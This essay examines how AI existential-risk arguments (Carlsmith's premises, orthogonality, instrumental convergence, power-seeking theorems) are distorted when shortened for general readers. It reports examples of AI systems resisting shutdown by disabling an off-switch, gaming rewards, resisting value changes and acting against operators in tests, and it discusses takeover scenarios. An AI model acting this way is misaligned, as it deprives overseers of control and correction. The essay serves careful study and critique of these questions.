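# What survives when technical AI risk arguments are compressed for lay audiences

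## The full argument and what a short version can leave out

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes both extinction and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of events to machines. The idea has a technical literature in philosophy and computer science. Its best-known early book-length treatment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to an AI system much better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) counts the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among those who have voiced significant concern, and cites public statements signed by leading researchers.

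Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) takes some fifty pages and more than 180 footnotes to set out one version of the argument. Most people meet the argument in a book for general readers, a talk, a video or a news story, where it may get a few sentences, an analogy or a single number. Compression means retelling such an argument in far fewer words for readers without the technical background. This is fine in itself, but it becomes a problem when it omits a needed premise (one without which the conclusion no longer follows) or a scope condition (a qualification such as "in principle" or "with current training methods" that specifies when a claim holds).

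The central worry in this literature is misalignment, where an AI system has aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend and would not want. The system need not hate anyone or be conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the belief that only a conscious system could be dangerous in this way.

### Four ideas behind the worry

The orthogonality thesis is a reply to people who expect a very intelligent machine to know better than to do something monstrous. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed, "with some caveats", that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. Carlsmith gives the example of a sophisticated system programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, not convince it that it should win. The thesis removes one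 reason for comfort, but how much more it shows is disputed.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with very many final goals. A system designing a drug and a system running a railway have unrelated goals, but both fail if somebody switches them off halfway, and both would probably do better with more money and computing power. In the full argument, this idea explains why a machine without malice might still resist people or gather power, though whether it would, and how far it would go, is also disputed.

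The full argument also has to explain where a bad goal would come from. Goal specification, the task of stating or rewarding exactly what one wants an AI system to do, is harder than it sounds. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described a house-cleaning robot rewarded for reducing dust. The robot has no reason to spare a valuable object that is dusty, and it may rip open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. Its designers can add a rule about what to throw away, but they will struggle to write simple code that separates rubbish from belongings. Similar failures have occurred in small real cases. Thorstad cites an agent rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view, which learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

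A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its developer gets the reward right. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system pursues an aim that coincided with the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. Thorstad's example is an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Opening chests had always involved collecting keys, and when researchers put the agent somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The argument uses this idea to show that writing a better reward may not be enough.

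Even if all four ideas are correct, it does not follow that anyone will build a dangerous system, that its makers will miss the fault in testing, or that people will fail to stop it afterwards. These are questions about engineering, commerce and politics as much as about minds and goals, and a four-idea summary does not answer them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked about the period up to 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see that date. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what power over humans would do for them. His argument about such systems has six steps, listed below with Thorstad's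 short labels.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
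| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith can multiply them: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is about 5 percent.

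The third premise is the easiest to misremember. It is that building an aligned system is harder than building a faulty one that looks good enough for somebody to release, not that alignment is impossible or hard in absolute terms. Carlsmith gave this only 40 percent, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, and partly because companies have their own reasons (lawsuits, regulators, personal safety) not to release something they do not trust. He was similarly cautious about the fifth premise. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the permanent defeat of the whole species.

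He was unsure of the total. His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if somebody deployed a dangerous system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

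In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, still for 2070, without new figures for the separate premises. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys the entire future of the human species. This estimate has no end date and is not calculated from the six premises. It covers a broader question than the first two, so the three are not directly comparable, though a journalist might naturally present them as a steady climb.

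### What happens when a premise drops out

This short version of the argument sounds complete. Companies will be able to build very powerful AI agents, they have strong reasons to do so, some of those agents will seek power on a huge scale, and that would be a catastrophe for humanity.

Two premises have gone. The story includes nothing about whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look fine, and nothing about whether people could contain the damage. Leaving a premise out has the same effect on the sum as giving it 100 percent. So with alignment difficulty and disempowerment missing, Carlsmith's own figures give 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.95, which is about 32 percent. That is more than six times his estimate. (Strictly, 32 percent is nobody's estimate. The 65 percent for power-seeking already assumed that alignment had turned out to be difficult, and a careful person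 who dropped that assumption would have to think again about the rest.)

The more doubtful a premise is, the more its omission matters. Leaving out only the last premise, at 95 percent, barely raises the total, from 5.1 to 5.4 percent, while leaving out only alignment difficulty, at 40 percent, raises it to about 13 percent.

The effect of leaving out premises also depends on whose estimates are used. For Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. As a group, they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises (80, 90 and 58 percent) and much lower ones to the last three (25, 5 and 40 percent). Multiplied together, their figures give about 0.2 percent. Without alignment difficulty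 and disempowerment, which the short story above omits, the result is about 7 percent, more than thirty times as high.

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is at the other end. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* uses a three-premise version of the argument and gives the premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, for an overall probability of 77 percent. Leaving out the difficulty of alignment raises that only to 81 percent, because he was already almost sure of that premise. A short version that omits it can therefore be a fair summary of Soares's view but seriously distort Carlsmith's.

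The three-premise version is Carlsmith's own, from the appendix to his report, and is a good example of how to shorten an argument without breaking it. He folded incentives into alignment difficulty, combined the last three steps into one, and revised his estimates so that they still accounted for all six original premises. Alignment difficulty went down from 40 to 35 percent because the estimate no longer assumed strong incentives, and the combined final step got 20 percent. With 65 percent for the first premise, the product is again about 5 percent.

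Soares thinks the six-step version isn't neutral. He worries about what forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single step a probability near 100 percent, and they struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, so an argument with more steps tends to get a lower total probability whatever its merits. Six steps at 90 percent each multiply to 53 percent. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland similarly suspected that Carlsmith lowered everyone's estimates of the risk by asking how the world might run into a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state of safety.

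Carlsmith granted the danger but pointed to the opposite one, that an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. The superforecasters' answers slightly support Soares. Their overall estimate of the probability that all six premises are true was 1 percent, five times what their separate answers imply. This is only weak evidence, because group medians for the separate premises need not multiply to the median overall estimate. Long and short versions can both mislead, so a popular author who condenses the six steps does not necessarily make the argument worse.

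### The ways a short version goes wrong

In the early days of Carlsmith's research team at Open Philanthropy, somebody summed up the hypotheses it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team understood that these were only possibilities, but anybody else would hear the same eight words as a forecast of what is likely.

Short versions sometimes drop the condition attached to a probability. Carlsmith's 40 percent chance of disempowerment assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Quoted alone, as a 40 percent chance that AI disempowers humanity, the figure is more than seven times his actual estimate, which the table puts at 5.4 percent. Specialists drop conditions too. Thorstad restates all six premises as unconditional claims and says so in a footnote. This causes no error there, because he is examining the reasons for the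 premises and never multiplies their probabilities.

Two premises can merge into one, usually because a single word, such as "misaligned", covers both. Thorstad observes that a system which placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned by the usual definitions. Almost anyone can accept that future systems will be misaligned to that extent, but a short version that moves straight from there to machines taking over the world treats a very hard claim as part of the easy one. Something similar happens, more carefully, in Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023). Where Carlsmith compares the difficulty of building two kinds of system, Hadshar makes the simpler claim that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human ones. Her version drops both the comparison and the qualification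 about systems that look attractive to deploy. She has room, as a newspaper column does not, to print the two sets of claims side by side and warn that they are not identical.

An analogy introduced to make a claim understandable can end up being treated as a reason to believe it. A popular one in this field is that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, who are more intelligent but not stronger, so humans should think hard before building something more intelligent than themselves. This illustrates well why intelligence might matter, but as an argument Carlsmith calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on them. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, while people will choose a great deal about how they build AI. The analogy supports the conclusion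 only if the two cases are alike in the respects that matter, and whether they are is still in dispute.

Finally, a short version can sound more confident than the original even when it keeps the same number. "A researcher has calculated a 5 percent risk" gives the right figure but leaves out the range from 1 to 40 percent, the way Carlsmith's estimate shifted with his mood, and his request that readers hold the figures very lightly.

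Any of these losses is harmless if the conclusion still follows from what is left and what the audience would accept without argument. Carlsmith's last premise looks safe to skip, since few people need persuading that permanent loss of control over the future would be terrible. Even so, the superforecasters gave it only 40 percent. Carlsmith replied that the question was largely ethical and that he saw little reason to defer to them on it. Alignment difficulty is not safe to skip, because an engineer who hears the argument without it will want to know why developers don't simply build safe systems, and the conclusion doesn't follow without an answer.

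Whether an omission matters depends on the conclusion the short version is meant to support. A 5 percent risk justifies serious research about as well as a 32 percent risk does, and neither shows that disaster will probably happen. An omission can change whether the argument supports a claim in between, such as that the danger is greater than one in ten. Some omissions make the danger look smaller, such as reporting Carlsmith's 5 percent without adding that he thought of it as a lower bound and that it excludes routes to disaster other than misaligned power-seeking.

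### How good was the long version?

Garfinkel complained that the technical argument, treated here as the standard for popular versions, had not been checked much either. He told Lempel and colleagues in 2020 that beyond Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, there was very little detailed writing on how an AI accident could become an existential catastrophe. Few sceptics had gone through the reasoning point by point. Many had only asked why such a clever machine would do something so stupid. The orthogonality thesis already answers that objection, and Garfinkel himself defended that answer.

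He thought that people inside the community that took the risk seriously tended to blame themselves when they noticed a gap in the arguments. They supposed that someone more expert had filled it, perhaps in a private document they had not seen, and they took the arguments' wide acceptance as a sign of heavy vetting. Lempel called this an information cascade. The specialists were trusting one another in the same way that a lay audience trusts a short version, by assuming that a full version exists somewhere and that someone has checked it.

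Garfinkel compared his position to that of a reader who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a published proof. The theorem may still be true, and perhaps someone can repair the proof, but for now the proof does not establish it. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident had dropped by roughly a factor of ten. He still supported more research, and asked the interviewers to add at the end that the world had spent more on the animated film *The Boss Baby* than on long-term AI safety and governance, and that the field deserved at least five times the film's budget.

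The complaint is less true than it was. Carlsmith's report came out the following year. His team wanted thoughtful outsiders to be able to follow its reasoning and point out mistakes without having to trust the team, and reviewers have since published their own figures for each of his premises. Hadshar reviewed the evidence and concluded that it does not justify great confidence either that the existential risk from misaligned power-seeking is large or that there is no such risk. But closer reading has also turned up gaps. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a version strong enough for the conclusion people draw from it, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar verdict on the narrower claim that AI systems will resist being switched off. So when a popular book goes straight from "survival is useful to the machine" to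 "the machine will fight to survive", the step between them may have been missing from the original argument rather than cut from the short version.

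## Orthogonality: from "possible" to "to be expected"

Bostrom's original wording of the orthogonality thesis is more careful than most retellings. His claim was that an agent could "in principle" have almost any final goal, whether it was very stupid or very clever. He put "more or less" before both the intelligence and the goal, and he was describing how "possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end, whatever that end is.

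"More or less" allows for a few odd cases. A very stupid system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" limits the thesis to what could exist. Bostrom added in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. He also thought that people could often predict a particular machine's goals. If its designers are competent, for example, their intentions are the best guide.

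### The argument for the thesis

The usual argument starts from what people would do for money. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of making microscopic titanium cubes. A competent person who had to sell such cubes to feed a family could work out how to make a great many of them, and wouldn't give up because cubes are boring. None of the calculations about metal and machinery depends on the family, so another mind could act directly on the same calculations, with no family and no payment. It might understand what humans mean by "good", and even pass an ethics exam, but it would choose whatever produced the most cubes.

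Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form is that at least one possible mind pursues making paperclips, since that is a solvable problem. The strong form adds that wanting paperclips brings no difficulty beyond that of making them, so such a mind need not be twisted, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself. The strong form would be false if, say, a machine could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are, and that blind spot made it a worse planner than someone doing the same job for pay.

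Both forms of the thesis concern designs that could exist, so "strong" does not mean "likely", though it is easily misread that way. The Arbital entry also warns that the thesis is not meant to hold for every way of building agents. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that when agents have to compete and improve themselves, goals that favour intelligence, open options and knowledge of the world have an advantage over other goals. This may well be right, but it is compatible with both of Yudkowsky's forms, because agents with other goals could be rare and still be possible.

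One of the supporting arguments on Arbital shows how little it takes for the weak form to be true. If a million binary digits describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds. Anyone who claims that some mind has a certain property needs only one example, while anyone who claims that no mind has it must be right about all of them. Yudkowsky admitted that this argument works for any property, so it supports the possibility of a kind mind as well as one obsessed with paperclips. It doesn't indicate which of these minds a company will end up with. He wanted the thesis to support the conclusions that people could build a nice AI and that they could also fail, in which case the AI would not decide to be nice on its own.

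### How "could" turns into "will"

Bostrom kept the "can" when he wrote for the public. In a 2014 extract, he compared AI with a scaly green alien from space and wrote that the AI's motives "can be far less humanlike". The news and opinion site Hot Air ran the passage under the headline *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines*. Bostrom's sentence is about the motives a machine might lack. To conclude from it that readers should be terrified, one would also need at least a rough idea of how likely such a machine is, which the sentence doesn't provide.

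One sceptic makes a different mistake, presenting the whole case as if it rested on one premise. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the blogger apxhard wrote that "The fear stems from a belief called 'The Orthogonality Thesis'", and explained the thesis, accurately enough, as the idea that intelligent systems can have all kinds of goals. A reader could easily conclude that refuting the thesis would remove the danger, or that the thesis alone is enough to establish it.

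The supplement shows that a popular text can keep the qualification. Its short version is "Minds of similar intelligence won't necessarily share similar values." A few lines later, it adds in one sentence that this has no bearing on how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular objective. Yudkowsky and Soares do think that training tends to produce strange and unwanted preferences, but they call that a separate point and refer readers to the book's fourth chapter.

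Specialists also slide from "possible" to "to be expected", and the thesis's name makes this easier. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, but in statistics it often means uncorrelated. The abstract of Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* (2013), an early defence of the thesis, restates it as the idea that goals and intelligence are "independent of each other", although the paper argues for a narrower claim about which agents can exist and which ones people could build. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett correctly explain that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and good values in practice. A few paragraphs later, they conclude from it that an agent's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals. These claims conflict, because if intelligence and good values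 are correlated in practice, an agent's intelligence does provide some information about its goals.

The full slide begins with the claim that a brilliant mind with a worthless goal could exist. This becomes the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated among the minds people will actually build, and then that the goals of those minds will be something like a random draw from all possible goals. Since very few possible goals leave room for human beings, the conclusion is that the minds we build will probably be dangerous.

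The first step mistakes what is possible for what is to be expected. Georges Perec wrote an entire novel in French without the letter e, so such novels are possible, but nobody who opens a French novel expects one. The second step also fails, because intelligence and goals can be unrelated without goals being drawn at random. If developers gave every system the same harmless goal, from the least intelligent to the most, intelligence and goals would be unrelated and every system would be safe. The random draw is a further assumption about how developers work, and it needs its own evidence.

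Critics call this equivocation. They say advocates defend the claim about possibility, which is nearly impossible to deny, and then rely on the claim about likelihood when they say how worried people should be. Defenders reply that popular accounts don't rest the case on orthogonality alone. These accounts usually add instrumental convergence, the difficulty of specifying goals, or a race between companies or countries, and use orthogonality only to counter the intuition that a clever machine would be kind.

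The main texts mostly support the defenders. Bostrom moved straight on to instrumental convergence, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave separate reasons for expecting bad goals. Apxhard's post shows that at least one reader came away with the other impression, but not that the advocates wrote it. Still, extra premises can take the argument from "possible" to "to be expected" only if one of them is about which goals real developers will produce. Instrumental convergence is about what agents would do given most of the goals they might have, so adding it to orthogonality shows only what to expect if goals came out at random.

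Bostrom did have a premise that could take the argument from "possible" to "to be expected". Just before stating the orthogonality thesis, he claimed that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island, than one with human-like values. This is a claim about engineering, and the thesis doesn't support it. He made it in 2012, before anyone had built a large language model, which learns by predicting enormous quantities of human writing. Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment plays the same role in his argument.

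People who reject the thesis often have the stronger reading in mind. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought that anyone who accepted its "practical version" could no longer see education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". That is a fair objection to the claim that intelligence and values are unrelated in practice, but not to Bostrom's claim, which is only about what is possible "in principle".

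### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, objected instead that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduced the case to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They thought both premises were true when read charitably. But the first is then about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater and includes the ability to reconsider one's goals, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which serves a fixed goal. The conclusion doesn't follow from premises that use the word differently, and they argued that giving it the same meaning in both makes at least one of them false.

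Programs that play Go far better than any human are superintelligent in the instrumental sense, but they threaten nobody because they never consider anything beyond the board. A defender of the risk argument might answer that a much better program would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon replied that such a program would already be thinking beyond the game. If it can conclude that it should kill everyone to improve its chances of winning, it seems arbitrary to say that it can't also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

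Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that the machine could think both thoughts, but that what matters is whether it would accept the second and act on it. It can judge whether another goal is better than its own only by the standard of its present goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would switch to nature conservation only if that led to more paperclips, which it almost never would. (He allowed for exceptions, such as a stronger machine offering a mountain of paperclips in return for the switch.) So instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

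Häggström admitted that this argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what is in dispute. The machine would abandon its paperclip goal if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubted that all three conditions hold but did not rule it out.

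In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replied to the third of these conditions. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation not to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards a view of this type. But the view concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement, so it doesn't rule out a machine that declares killing wrong and then kills everybody. These philosophers would conclude that the machine never really judged killing to be wrong.

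These replies make a good case that a brilliant and indifferent mind is possible. They are less effective against a more modest objection, which Dung attributes to the philosopher Peter Railton. The objection is that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so systems that become highly intelligent usually also acquire some morality. As Dung points out, this is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom stated it but would undermine the argument for existential risk.

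The argument that Müller and Cannon attacked is already compressed. It has two premises where Carlsmith has six, and the second omits the qualifiers "more or less" and "in principle". Häggström was content to defend this version because he took its conclusion, that AI poses an existential risk, to mean only that the probability of catastrophe is not zero, which two premises about what can happen do support. He also warned that people tend to hear "nonzero" as "very small", which he did not mean. His own estimate was around 10 percent for the next hundred years, and he referred readers to a whole book for his reasons.

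### What trained models seem to value

The orthogonality thesis is about possible minds, so measurements of existing models cannot refute it, but they can test the stronger reading that a system's capability does not predict its values.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. From each model's choices, they calculated how much it valued each outcome. The more capable two models were, the more similar their values tended to be. The researchers suspected that this was because the models had learned from overlapping data, but whatever the reason, values in these models were not independent of capability.

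The models converged on a mixture of values. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, with a few capable exceptions, and larger models were also less willing to have their values changed later. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Further training could alter such preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, even in situations the training had not covered. A model can thus get different values without first becoming more or less intelligent, much as one would expect from Bostrom's thesis.

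Whether these are values at all is less certain. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each ordered from least to most desirable, and had models compare every statement with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison only if it never became less likely to choose the statement as the statement improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent of the time, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54 percent. When the models could reason before answering, they passed 59 and 74 percent of the time. The test is harsh because one small dip counts as a failure, so a model that often fails may still have broadly sensible preferences. But the results don't fit the idea that more intelligent models have firmer goals.

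Other studies found weaker links with size, or none.

- *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of humans. Making a model ten times larger reduced the distance between them by about 21 percent. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model nearly a thousand times larger.
- *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports no systematic relationship between size and willingness to endorse such limits, across three families of models.
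- *Value Portrait* (2025) covers 44 models, most of which put benevolence, security and self-direction first. Within a family, the larger models had more pronounced preferences for some values over others.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn human values from the same text that gives them knowledge. This is plausible for systems that learn only by imitating human writing, though it doesn't show that other systems are impossible. Most commercial models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns a reward. Dung argues that reinforcement learning comes close to orthogonality in practice, since developers can train a system to earn almost any reward very well. Some game-playing systems have learned to go in circles for points without playing the game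 properly. He leaves open whether such a wide choice of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

Myers and Everett add that capable models agree with human moral intuitions largely because companies have put much effort into training them to. A capable model that never had this training, or was retrained to remove its effects, agrees less. If this is right, today's correlation between capability and good behaviour could disappear when developers are careless or rushed.

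### Which conclusion the thesis supports

The belief that Bostrom set out to correct is common. Across nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI system before and after reading about a breakthrough that rapidly increased its intelligence. They rated it as more moral afterward, although they had read nothing about its values improving. The orthogonality thesis is a good answer to this inference, and it survives compression well when a popular author uses it for that purpose.

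*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows what a careful argument can conclude from orthogonality. Training a system to be very intelligent "doesn't guarantee" that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident, before releasing such a system, that it won't seek power. That is a reason to test it thoroughly and to delay its release if the tests are poor.

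Someone who used to think a smart AI would be good should therefore take the danger more seriously after hearing the argument. How much more seriously depends on which goals developers aim for and how reliably training produces them. The orthogonality thesis has no bearing on either, so it cannot support the claim that a smart AI will be bad.

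## Instrumental convergence: from "useful" to "will seize power"

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a three-line lecture slide to explain why a machine might resist its owner. A robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and that it must therefore disable its off-switch. The robot does this to complete its errand, not because it fears death or wants power for its own sake.

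A slide from another talk, by Russell (2019), adds that a robot that is uncertain about its objective "won't behave this way". Suppose such a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner, and only the owner knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching itself off. If the robot waits and leaves the switch alone, the owner will let a good plan go ahead and stop a bad one, which is worth 5 on average. So this robot has a reason to keep its off-switch working. Russell wants engineers to build robots like this one, and he uses the coffee example to show what goes wrong with a fixed objective.

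The condition is easy to miss in a retelling. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an article about Russell's book for general readers, explains that a machine's surest way to avoid shutdown is to disable the switch, and applies this to "any intelligent system with a specific objective". The word "specific" preserves Russell's condition, but readers new to it would probably not notice.

The argument goes back at least to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He thought that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", such as a drive to improve themselves. He defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". By that definition they are defaults that a careful engineer might remove, but the word suggests something more like hunger. Bostrom objected to the word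 for that reason. He pointed out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so helps them avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their goals.

Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its name and listed five things that would help with a wide range of goals: surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He qualified nearly all of them. An agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake would still care about it "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions, if its goal extends into the future. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive. Even intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom's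 most alarming prediction, that a machine would go on acquiring resources without limit, was mainly about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He thought other powerful agents might change this in ways nobody yet fully understood.

### Three claims about power

In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that because certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a stronger one, which the argument for catastrophe needs and Bostrom's definition doesn't include.

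| Claim | About AI systems | About people and money |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Power would help with a wide range of goals | Money would help most people get what they want |
| Pursuit | Many AI systems would try to get power | Most people try to earn money |
| Catastrophic pursuit | Many would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control | Hardly anyone tries to gain total control over everybody else |

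Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives a more ordinary reason why people don't pursue everything useful to them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might well fail.

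Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or improve its own mind, the milk would arrive later. Similarly, if someone is reaching for the coffee robot's off switch, disabling the switch may be the quickest way to get the coffee, but if nobody is nearby, it wastes time.

Gallow thinks the word "incentivised" hides this problem. Saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power can mean that it would benefit from having power, which is easy to defend, or that it would be rational for it to seek power, which is much harder to defend. He calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker defends the weak claim when challenged and uses the strong one the rest of the time.

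Popular versions usually argue that an AI will pursue certain sub-goals because they are useful to it. In an explanation of Bostrom's thesis for the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher wrote that a superintelligent AI is likely to pursue certain sub-goals "for the simple reason" that they will enable it to achieve its final goals. Yudkowsky's best-known line, which Gallow quotes, is that an AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this is only a claim about usefulness. Anyone who concludes from it that the AI will kill them has assumed that it would want those particular atoms enough to take them, and that nothing else it cares about would stop it. Yudkowsky does believe that AI would kill us, and has called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen"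 if people built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, but he needs other arguments to support that conclusion.

Academic authors shorten the thesis in the same way. Thorstad cites three recent papers on AI risk that define instrumental convergence only as a claim about what would be useful.

To argue that a machine will pursue power catastrophically, and not merely find it useful, advocates usually add that the machine will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that a slight misalignment isn't enough. The machine would have to put far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people, or want something else so strongly that it outweighed the harm. He doubts that developers will build many machines like that. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving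 everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because companies train their models to answer such questions well, and a model may behave differently when carrying out a long task than when answering a question about one. Models have also acted against their operators in some laboratory tests.

### What the theorem proves

The informal argument left many people unpersuaded, so some researchers looked for a mathematical one. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli. Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, discussed it on the podcast AXRP that year.

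The mathematics describes an agent's world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. For example, a robot in a hallway might be able to switch itself off for good or enter one of three rooms that it can never leave. This world has five states, and all but the hallway are permanent.

A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. Later rewards count for less. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its value, a reward two steps away for 81 percent, and so on. If the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and the optimal policy is the one that earns the highest total.

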